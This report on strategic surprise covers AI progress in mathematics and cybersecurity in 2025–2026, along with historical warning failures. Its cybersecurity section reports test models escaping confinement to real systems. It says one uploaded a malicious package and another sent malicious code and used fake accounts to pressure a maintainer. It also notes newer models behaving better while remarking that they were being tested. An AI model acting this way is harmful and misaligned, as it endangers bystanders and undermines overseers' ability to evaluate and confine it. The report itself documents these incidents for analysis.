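The measured gap between American and Chinese models depends heavily on the test. Qi reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on an index from Artificial Analysis, then fell to twelfth after the company added harder engineering and science tasks in October. It scored 47, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. In April, by contrast, Caixin Global (2026) reported a Stanford finding that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7 percent apart. These comparisons all exclude unreleased models.

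The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. According to Qi, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. At that pace, a seven-month lag represents about as much progress as a 13-month lag did previously.

Those alarmed by R1's capability in January 2025 were closer to the truth than those who dismissed it. Officials who had counted on a lead of several years needed to change their plans, and Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier for almost two years since. The skeptics were right that DeepSeek had not overtaken the Americans and that building such a company cost more than $6 million. Investors who feared for chip sales were badly wrong. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, find that new AI computing capacity has been doubling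 every nine months. They also find that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

The importance of chips may become clearer in 2027. On November 19, 2026, a new American rule restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. One of them also says better defenses against distillation are partly responsible for delays to Z.ai's next large model. Because both restrictions are tightening at once, a wider gap in 2027 would not by itself show which one caused it.

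## AI in mathematics, 2025–2026

Estimates of DeepSeek's progress depended on which test people used and who had chosen it. Mathematics offers firmer evidence, because computers can check many proofs and mathematicians keep lists of unsolved problems. In July 2025 the best AI systems were about as good at mathematics as the best high-school students. By the end of November 2026 AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably mathematics' most famous open problem.

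### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for high-school students. The people who set the problems already knew the answers, so the result was only indirect evidence of the systems' ability to do mathematical research.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed on a flat surface. He thought that the maximum grew only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the model's proof.

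In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up" in finite time. OpenAI's model proved that it can, at least when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result massive but controversial. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put the computing cost at $15 million or more and wrote that the solution built on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, disagrees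 with OpenAI about who contributed what.

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on about 9 percent. It fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 percent. Leech et al. very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the full cost per result was about 11 times as high, which is still low for a research result.

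One manuscript concerned the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis places them on its center line. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver of the strip. The model ruled them out across an eighth of the strip's width on each side. The number theorist Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, said no one had imagined proving this without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. On November 20, about six weeks later, Alpöge proved the full hypothesis with internal versions of Anthropic's Claude.

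*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a year was four. Ranking by mentions favors old conjectures with well-known names and leaves out work such as developing a new theory. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead has language models judge which of two problems matters more. The October release alone included proofs for 90 of the 500 problems on that list. Neither ranking supports the idea that AI was solving only obscure problems.

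### The forecasts

In 2022 a forecasting tournament brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with what happened. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) asked 339 experts when AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus answered two similar questions, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (Metaculus, 2024) and *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* (isinlor, 2020).

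| Forecast | Who made it | Probability or date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | Specialists, 2022 | 8.6% | Gold in July 2025 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% | Gold in July 2025 |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | Median expert, 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Navier–Stokes, September 2026 |
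| AI solves the next Millennium Prize Problem to fall | Metaculus users, November 2025 | 38% | OpenAI's model, building on human work |
| AI solves one independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes it | 17 Metaculus users, June 2026 | Median of December 2035 | Solution in September 2026, but with disputed human contributions |

One bad forecast proves little, since events with a 9 percent chance sometimes happen. But both groups also underestimated AI on three other tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, the specialists had given the four outcomes a 24.6 percent chance and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. The same progress in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so the mistakes were not independent. The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper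 than it did, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

The 10 percent forecast for 2027 was close to the historical rate. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 25 years, or about 8 percent for any two-year period. That rate would have been a sensible prior if AI had changed nothing. The experts disagreed widely about the chance by 2030, which a quarter of them put at 50 percent or more and another quarter at 10 percent or less.

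The last forecast in the table is harder to score because journals can take years to review a long proof. A week after the Navier–Stokes solution was announced, Aaronson thought that probably no human had yet read and understood all 166 pages. A forecaster could have expected AI to solve the problem in 2026 and still have given a much later date for publication. Even so, the forecast responded slowly to events. In November 2025 the median was June 2035. By June 2026, after the unit distance disproof, it had moved to December 2035. There were only 17 forecasters, so a few who never updated their answers could explain this.

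### The Erdős false alarm

The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website of the hundreds of problems Erdős left, and lists a problem as "open" if he is not aware of a solution. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten of these problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom replied that the model had only found published papers he did not know about. Weil deleted the post, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

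Weil's announcement was a false alarm about original proofs, but it contained a real signal that GPT-5 could search a large, scattered literature and match old papers to problems that a specialist thought were unsolved. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) attributes much of AI's later success to a similar ability to connect ideas from different fields. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognized one of his own techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems in October 2026, and described the solutions as deeply creative.

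Nobody seems to have surveyed mathematicians before and after the false alarm of October 2025, so its effect on their beliefs is uncertain, but it probably made them more careful. Patel recalls that when models began to solve open Erdős problems in early 2026, a common response was that nobody had seriously tried the problems or that a similar solution already existed. Both possibilities were reasonable to check after the false alarm.

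If there was a cry-wolf effect among specialists, it did not last. Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years proving one of Erdős's conjectures, judged a 2026 solution by GPT-5.4 Pro worthy of "The Book," Erdős's imaginary collection of perfect proofs. By August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) was describing answers to Erdős problems as AI's greatest mathematical successes. Two days after the October release, Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) began publishing mathematicians' first responses. One respondent, Tim Santens, had considered the new zeta function result "complete science fiction." The respondents chose to write in, so they may not have been typical of mathematicians.

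Better evidence may also have limited the damage to trust. Weil had asked readers to take his word, but 42 percent of the October 2026 results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If the proof passes, readers hardly need to rely on the company's reputation. They only need to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, and for the zeta function result that statement is nine lines long.

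Errors still occur. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts and repaired 14 other proofs. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for advanced mathematics, but people outside the companies do much of the checking. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, which opposed a Caltech contest for solving research problems with AI, complained that mathematicians must verify companies' announcements, and sometimes discredit them, without pay or recognition. A company that gains publicity from a true announcement and loses little from a false one has a reason to set a lower alarm threshold, announcing results on weaker evidence than mathematicians would like.

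### A jump or a threshold crossing

If decision makers had similar expectations to the experts on the panel, AI's progress in mathematics was a capability jump relative to those expectations. It is harder to tell whether it was also a jump relative to the previous trend, because steady improvement can produce a sudden burst of results once AI becomes able to solve the problems people care about.

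Suppose the difficulty of 4,000 open problems follows a bell curve, and each new model can handle problems one standard deviation harder than the last. A model whose limit is four standard deviations below the average problem would probably solve none of them. The next four models would solve about 5, 91, 635 and 2,000. Ability rises by the same amount each time, but someone who only counts solved problems would see almost no progress at first and then a rapid increase.

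In a true jump, by contrast, one model would improve on its predecessor by much more than usual. Researchers could test for this by giving old and new models the same problems, ranging from contest questions to open conjectures, with the same computing budget and supporting software. A smooth rise in the difficulty they can handle would indicate a threshold crossing rather than a jump. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* project already has a list of unsolved problems whose solutions a computer program can check. The test would need easier problems too, because older models might all score zero on that list.

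Keeping the budget constant is important because spending varied widely. The Navier–Stokes solution cost thousands of times as much as a typical result in the October release. OpenAI also chose to try about 4,000 problems, so part of that month's burst of results came from the number of attempts rather than a better model.

METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, a finding Patel also cites. This is evidence of a real acceleration, but a far smaller one than the rise in the number of famous problems solved. It fits an accelerating trend that crossed a threshold better than a single leap, though it covers only one company and is not specific to mathematics.

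Patel also lists milestones that make progress look fairly regular. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any high-school contest problems, in 2025 they won Olympiad gold, and in 2026 they solved open problems. But he chose these milestones after he knew what came next, which is the kind of hindsight Wohlstetter warned about. Someone in 2024 could also have expected progress to stall at contest problems.

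The number of famous problems solved would have been a poor indicator for a government because it stayed low until models were already very capable. Contest scores rose earlier. In the 2022 tournament, a formula that extended current trends did at least as well as the individual forecasters across all 38 questions with known outcomes. But to use such a formula for warning, someone would have had to decide beforehand that progress on contest problems would carry over to research.

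### Who changed their minds

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, follows AI closely and has been both skeptical and enthusiastic about it. In January 2026 he told Epoch AI's podcast that models were at about the level of a contest problem. *The Month AI Conquered Math*, published in The Algorithmic Bridge, called that assessment obsolete by May. By August, Litt saw "the start of a massive explosion of mathematical outputs" (*The End of Mathematics*, 2026). His January assessment may have been right at the time, since he was describing existing models rather than predicting the next ones. Outsiders also could not test the companies' internal models, one of which produced the disproof of the unit distance conjecture.

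Aaronson wrote in September that he had been wrong about AI. He recalled skeptical computer scientists saying twenty years earlier that dangerous AI would not arrive without warning. The time to panic would be when signs appeared, such as AI agents escaping containment and solving Millennium Prize Problems. He thought the signs had now arrived and criticized people who respond by choosing a more distant one. The skeptics had in effect named warning indicators in advance, but informally and without agreeing on what anyone should do when they appeared. Mathematical results could serve as indicators even if they had no practical use. In October, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical applications for any of the new results.

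Some AI researchers were surprised too. "We never want to be in a situation again where we underestimate the AI," Noam Brown said in an interview (Patel, 2026).

Patel changed his mind in November. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Mathematics was an important reason. He argues that AI research consists largely of well-defined problems with measurable results, so persistence and wide knowledge should work there as they do in mathematics. The comparison has limits, because a computer can check a finished proof cheaply, while testing an idea about training a large model may require an expensive experiment.

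In an essay that Patel quotes, the philosopher Toby Ord wrote that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize Problem without those abilities, but he conceded that its progress had been skewed toward work that is easy to verify, such as finding counterexamples. The counts do not show a skew toward counterexamples, which made up 21 percent of the October results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that they accounted for a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Ord's main point still holds, because these AI results all answered questions that people had already asked.

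Other critics questioned the value of the results more than AI's ability to produce them. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reported that mathematicians had learned little from the Navier–Stokes solution. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release, saying mathematicians had not asked for the work.

The AI researcher Ege Erdil still expects slower progress than Patel does. In a November debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the chance above 50 percent. Both agreed that society needs a plan even if the lower figure is right.

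## AI in cybersecurity, 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic, a private company, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model that had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model could break into computer networks, and it alarmed governments. Such a system might put people in danger, which the mathematical results of 2026 did not obviously do.

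This ability is dual-use because finding a flaw helps software makers repair it and criminals exploit it. Anthropic therefore did not release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to 11 partners and more than 40 other organizations so they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

### The measured trend

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested models' hacking ability since 2023 and made its tests harder as models improved. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. Mythos Preview completed such tasks 73 percent of the time.

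Each of these tasks tests a single skill, but a real attack on a company takes many steps across several machines, so AISI built simulated company networks. The first, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview also beat a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

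The hardest network is Zero Energy, which has stronger security than The Last Ones. Its designers did not deliberately leave a way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). They spent five months building it, and two OpenAI models beat it at the first attempt. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

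| Report in 2026 | Model | Test network | Full successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
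| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row but might still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would produce such a streak about 5 percent of the time. The low cost is perhaps more worrying, as half of the model's runs cost $168 or less.

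Some of the apparent jump may again be a threshold crossing. A model that must complete 32 steps, with a 90 percent chance of success at each, finishes about 3 percent of the time. At 96 percent per step, it finishes about 27 percent of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty, but small improvements on each step can still greatly raise the chance of finishing. Before any model had finished The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 was completing half the steps on average. The average number of steps completed would have been a better indicator for a government than the first complete success.

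The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy looks much more sudden. But *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, found smaller differences on individual skills. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 percent on simulated network attacks, compared with 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On finding and exploiting flaws, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 85 percent. Small gains in each skill could add up to a large gain on a long attack, but a test on which both models score near 100 percent can also hide a real difference between them.

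### What the tests leave out

The Last Ones had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Zero Energy was meant to resemble a well-defended system more closely, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the range still differed from a real company's network. AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse dangerous requests. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. One Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. A setup error also gave the models better starting access than AISI had intended.

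These conditions made the attack easier, but other differences could have made it easier or harder. Zero Energy was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment, which often gives an attacker more openings. AISI also thought a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might improve the models' results.

The lack of defenders probably matters most. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6, which would give a security team time to notice. In Irregular's tests of evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent. If that result carries over to real networks, the newer model is hardly better at staying hidden, although it is much better at getting in. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. "Hardened" evidently covers a range of defenses,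 and neither evaluation shows what would happen at a well-run bank with staff watching its network.

### How governments learned of Mythos Preview

Anthropic briefed senior American officials on the model's full offensive and defensive abilities before any external release, according to a company spokesperson quoted in heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* says the agencies briefed included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect American water, power and other essential services.

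The date of the first briefing is less clear. Some of Anthropic's partners had been using the model for several weeks by April 7. Officials knew by some time in March if "external release" includes giving the model to those partners, but they may have had only days' notice if it means the public announcement.

About a week before Anthropic announced Mythos, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of the largest technology companies about AI security, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported in *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* that a White House briefing had helped alarm Vance. He feared attacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants that local governments could not handle.

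On April 7 Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of major banks to the Treasury to warn them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). This was fast compared with earlier cases. The people with the evidence had understood it, reported it to the top of the government and convinced at least some of those who heard it.

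The response was slower in the agencies that had to do the work. Two weeks after the announcement, CISA had been briefed but could not use the model, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The National Security Agency, which gathers foreign intelligence, was already using it. CISA got full access only around June, and Defense One (2026) found that the White House had still not set clear rules for how CISA should use the model.

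Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) attributes the muddled response to the administration's cuts to CISA's staff and budget and to its dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk," so officials were receiving a warning from a company their own government was trying to blacklist.

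In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 organizations to 120. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that the White House feared misuse and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Anthropic denied having too little computing power. The risk of misuse posed a dilemma, because each additional organization could use the model to repair its own systems, but the model might also leak from it.

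Other governments learned at different times. AISI had early access and published its tests within weeks. The European Commission did not confirm an agreement on access until June 1, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The table separates the stages at which warning could have come and includes OpenAI's later Astra models for comparison.

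| Stage | Mythos Preview | OpenAI's Astra models |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | No public evidence of a specific warning | No public evidence of a specific warning |
| After training, before release | Anthropic briefs American officials | OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra may be dangerous; AISI tests GPT-6.2 Astra on November 10–13 |
| After release | Banks, the European Commission and others respond | AISI publishes its results on December 1, about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's launch |

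Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model reached the company's "Critical" level of danger. That level includes models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

It would have been hard to warn of Mythos Preview's hacking ability before the model was trained. Anthropic attributes that ability to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning, so there may have been no separate weapons project for a spy to discover. India's nuclear program presented a similar problem when its reactors had only civilian purposes. A government could still have used AISI's trend to forecast the danger, but not to predict the month it would arrive or which company would build the model.

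Mythos Preview was a technological surprise despite the briefings, because it overturned the administration's assumption that the government could leave AI companies largely alone. In February 2025, Vance told a summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry. By May 2026, the White House was considering formal oversight of the most advanced models.

Trump was due to sign a broad order on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from industry figures including the investor David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The order he signed on June 2 asked companies to voluntarily let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The Biden administration had required a similar review, but Trump revoked that requirement on his first day back in office.

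Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by disabling both for all customers. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, officials believed they had learned of a way around the models' safeguards. By October Anthropic was offering a later version, Mythos 5.1, to approved security professionals.

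### Earlier signals and reasons for doubt

AISI's results were one of several earlier signals. In 2025 GPT-5 finished 25th in one of the year's hardest hacking contests, ahead of 93 percent of human competitors. That November Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. Some security researchers doubted the account because it gave them few technical details to check.

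Much of the noise was marketing. In *Mythos or mirage*, an article published in May by Airbus's security business, Jowers (2026) wrote that the model had been met with "the usual industry fanfare" and that earlier enthusiasm for machine learning in security had usually ended in disappointment. That history made initial skepticism reasonable. A company that gains attention by calling its product too dangerous to release might do so even if the claim were false, so the announcement alone should not have changed anyone's view much.

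Anthropic offered some evidence that did not depend on trust. It described several flaws that software makers had since repaired, including one that had survived for 27 years. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The hash reveals nothing about the contents but lets anyone confirm later that the document has not changed, so Anthropic could commit itself to its findings without helping attackers. But Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that 99 percent of the flaws were still unrepaired in mid-April, so outsiders could check very little at first.

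AISI's evaluation was therefore more persuasive than the announcement, but people drew different lessons from it. The journalist Tom Quinn wrote that it was too early to judge, because AISI could not say whether the model threatened well-defended systems. He was right about the test's limits, but they were no reason for reassurance. The test network had no defenders, so the results could not show that Mythos Preview would fail against them either.

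Sacks accepted that the model could find flaws but objected that people were treating it "like some existential threat." He thought it would not be one if everyone used AI to repair their software. Software makers did respond, issuing repairs at record rates that summer. His argument applies less well to small organizations that are slow to install repairs, like the hospitals and water plants Vance had in mind.

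Both sides also had interests at stake. Sacks is a venture capitalist who favored light regulation, and the Journal noted that Anthropic had given money to a political group that wanted stricter rules for AI. Neither fact is evidence of what the model could do, so the government needed its own testers.

### Models under test enter real systems

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of the models got in by basic means. The incidents therefore gave little evidence of new skill, but they were a strong signal that developers could not reliably confine their models to test systems.

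Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9. Its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

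A model's mistaken belief about its surroundings may not fully explain its attacks. In a separate AISI test in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI said no harm resulted. When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so their better behavior is harder to interpret.

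The public learned of these incidents mostly from the organizations responsible for the models or the tests. Meta confirmed its case in August, and Google had confirmed its own by September. Other incidents may have gone unnoticed or unreported.

It is hard to show that the incidents changed policy. The June order and the Commerce Department's directive came before Anthropic's disclosures. In the autumn the US government set up a new AI task force and companies gave outside evaluators more access, but by then officials also had stronger models and the mathematical results to worry about.

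### Waiting for the attacks

In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defense. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said. By late September Martin had reported that attacks had not risen in step with the record number of repairs. The repairs may have prevented some attacks, just as Israel's mobilization in May 1973 may have deterred one, so the lack of a matching rise does not show that the warning was a false alarm.

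The NCSC continued its warnings on November 3, when its chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents, although experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

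That rise fits the timing of the June warning but does not confirm every part of it. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with existing hacking software and cheap open models. They had not needed a model like Mythos Preview. A government that had watched only the most capable models would have been monitoring the wrong tools for signs of the first wave of attacks.

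## Whether surprise is inevitable

Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview reached senior American officials before the public announcement, but the government was slow to respond. In most of the earlier cases, the warning process broke down before anyone had a clear warning to act on. The table shows what happened to the signals in each case, with a dash where the process had already stopped.

| Case | Collected? | Recognized? | Passed on? | Believed? | Acted on? |
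|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Partly | As signs of war, but not of a raid on Hawaii | Partly | Yes, for Southeast Asia | Too little |
| V-2, 1944 | Yes | Yes, despite a dispute over fuel | Yes | By most of those in charge | Yes |
| Soviet bomb, 1949 | Few | No | — | — | — |
| October War, 1973 | Yes | By many analysts, but not their chiefs | Partly | Only at the last moment | Late |
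| Indian test, 1974 | Yes, mostly in public | Not as a bomb program | — | — | — |
| DeepSeek's R1, 2025 | Yes, in public | By specialists | In general terms | By some officials | No specific preparation |
| AI in mathematics, 2026 | Yes, in public | Most forecasters underestimated them | — | — | — |
| AI in cybersecurity, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Slowly |

The process failed most often at recognition. People had evidence about Pearl Harbor, the Soviet and Indian bombs and AI's mathematical ability, but most did not see what it meant. The October War arguably belongs with these cases, because the chiefs of Israeli military intelligence overruled the analysts who had understood. Some entries are debatable. Kahn, for example, would say the Americans collected no true signals of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

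The trouble in these cases never started with a political leader rejecting a clear and correct warning. This fits poorly with Betts's view that leaders were usually at fault. But most of the cases involve new technology, and it takes an expert to judge whether a rocket or an AI model will work, so experts had more chances to make the crucial mistake.

The cases also cannot show how often warning fails. Anyone who studies only events that surprised people will find that warning failed every time.

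### Counting the attempts

Gat tried to avoid this problem by listing every twentieth-century attempt to start a war with a surprise attack. He found 13, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, and judged that all achieved surprise. He concluded that psychological explanations of particular failures are much less convincing as a result, because victims with very different leaders and intelligence services were all surprised.

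One objection is that the list may leave out attempts that failed. Gat replied that historians know the century's wars too well to have missed any. But the list would leave out attacks that governments planned and then called off, as Egypt may have done in May 1973. Suppose governments planned 40 surprise attacks and called off 27 because the intended victims had become alert. If the other 13 all achieved surprise, Gat's method would lead him to conclude that surprise always works, even though alertness had prevented about two-thirds of the attacks.

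Gat also argued that a perfect record would be astonishing even if attackers could wait for a good moment. It is less astonishing if they attack only when they can see that the victim is unprepared.

Gat thinks warning has some use. He treats Ukraine in 2022 as an exception, because American intelligence announced the invasion beforehand and missed the date by only two days. Barnea (2025), in *Strategic Surprise*, criticized him for treating surprise as almost inevitable. Gat denied that this was his conclusion and pointed to the tanks that Israel sent to the Golan in 1973 after reports of the Syrian build-up.

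### Betts's argument

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Betts made the best-known case that surprise is inevitable. He argued that no reorganization of intelligence agencies could prevent strategic failures, because three obstacles would remain.

The evidence is ambiguous. Analysts may have very little of it, or a great deal that conflicts. If they simplify it, leaders do not realize how uncertain the conclusion is. If they present all the contradictions, everyone tends to fall back on intuition, which usually means what they already believed.

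Trujillo (2012) explains in *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?* that analysts with conflicting evidence often become so ambivalent and cautious that their reports add little. Leaders can then quote whichever part supports their policy. Hillenkoetter's two dates for the Soviet bomb, three years apart, had this weakness.

Reforms also decay, because they take time and money and busy people abandon procedures that do not help with their daily work. Barnea describes an Israeli example in which two commissions, in 1963 and 1974, recommended that the prime minister have an independent intelligence adviser. Yehoshafat Harkabi, a former head of military intelligence, took the job. He resigned after a year, complaining that he lacked resources and that the agencies would not cooperate, and nobody has held the post since.

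Betts then considered the usual remedies and argued that each creates new problems. Worst-case analysis, which treats every threat as serious, is expensive and keeps real dangers from standing out. It can also provoke the enemy. In 1941 Stalin forbade patrols across the border because he feared that Germany would see them as preparations for an attack.

Another remedy is multiple advocacy, in which several people argue for different conclusions in front of the leader. Betts pointed out that giving all sides an equal hearing strengthens wrong arguments as well as right ones, and that a leader with no expertise must then decide which expert to believe. British ministers faced this problem in June 1943, when Cherwell and Jones disagreed about the German rocket. They made a good decision, but partly because bombing Peenemünde was sensible whichever man was right.

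A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the prevailing view. Colleagues can easily ignore objections they know the person has to make, and may then pay less attention to dissenters who mean what they say. *Instituting Devils Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* recounts how American officials tried to set up a system of devil's advocates after that war, an effort now largely forgotten. Israel has also had a unit of official contrarians, and Hamas still surprised the country in 2023, though we do not know how many smaller mistakes the unit prevented.

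Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend a devil's advocate for policymakers as well as for intelligence analysts. This avoids part of Betts's objection, because the advocate would only have to get officials to write a plan for an unlikely event, not convince them that it was going to happen.

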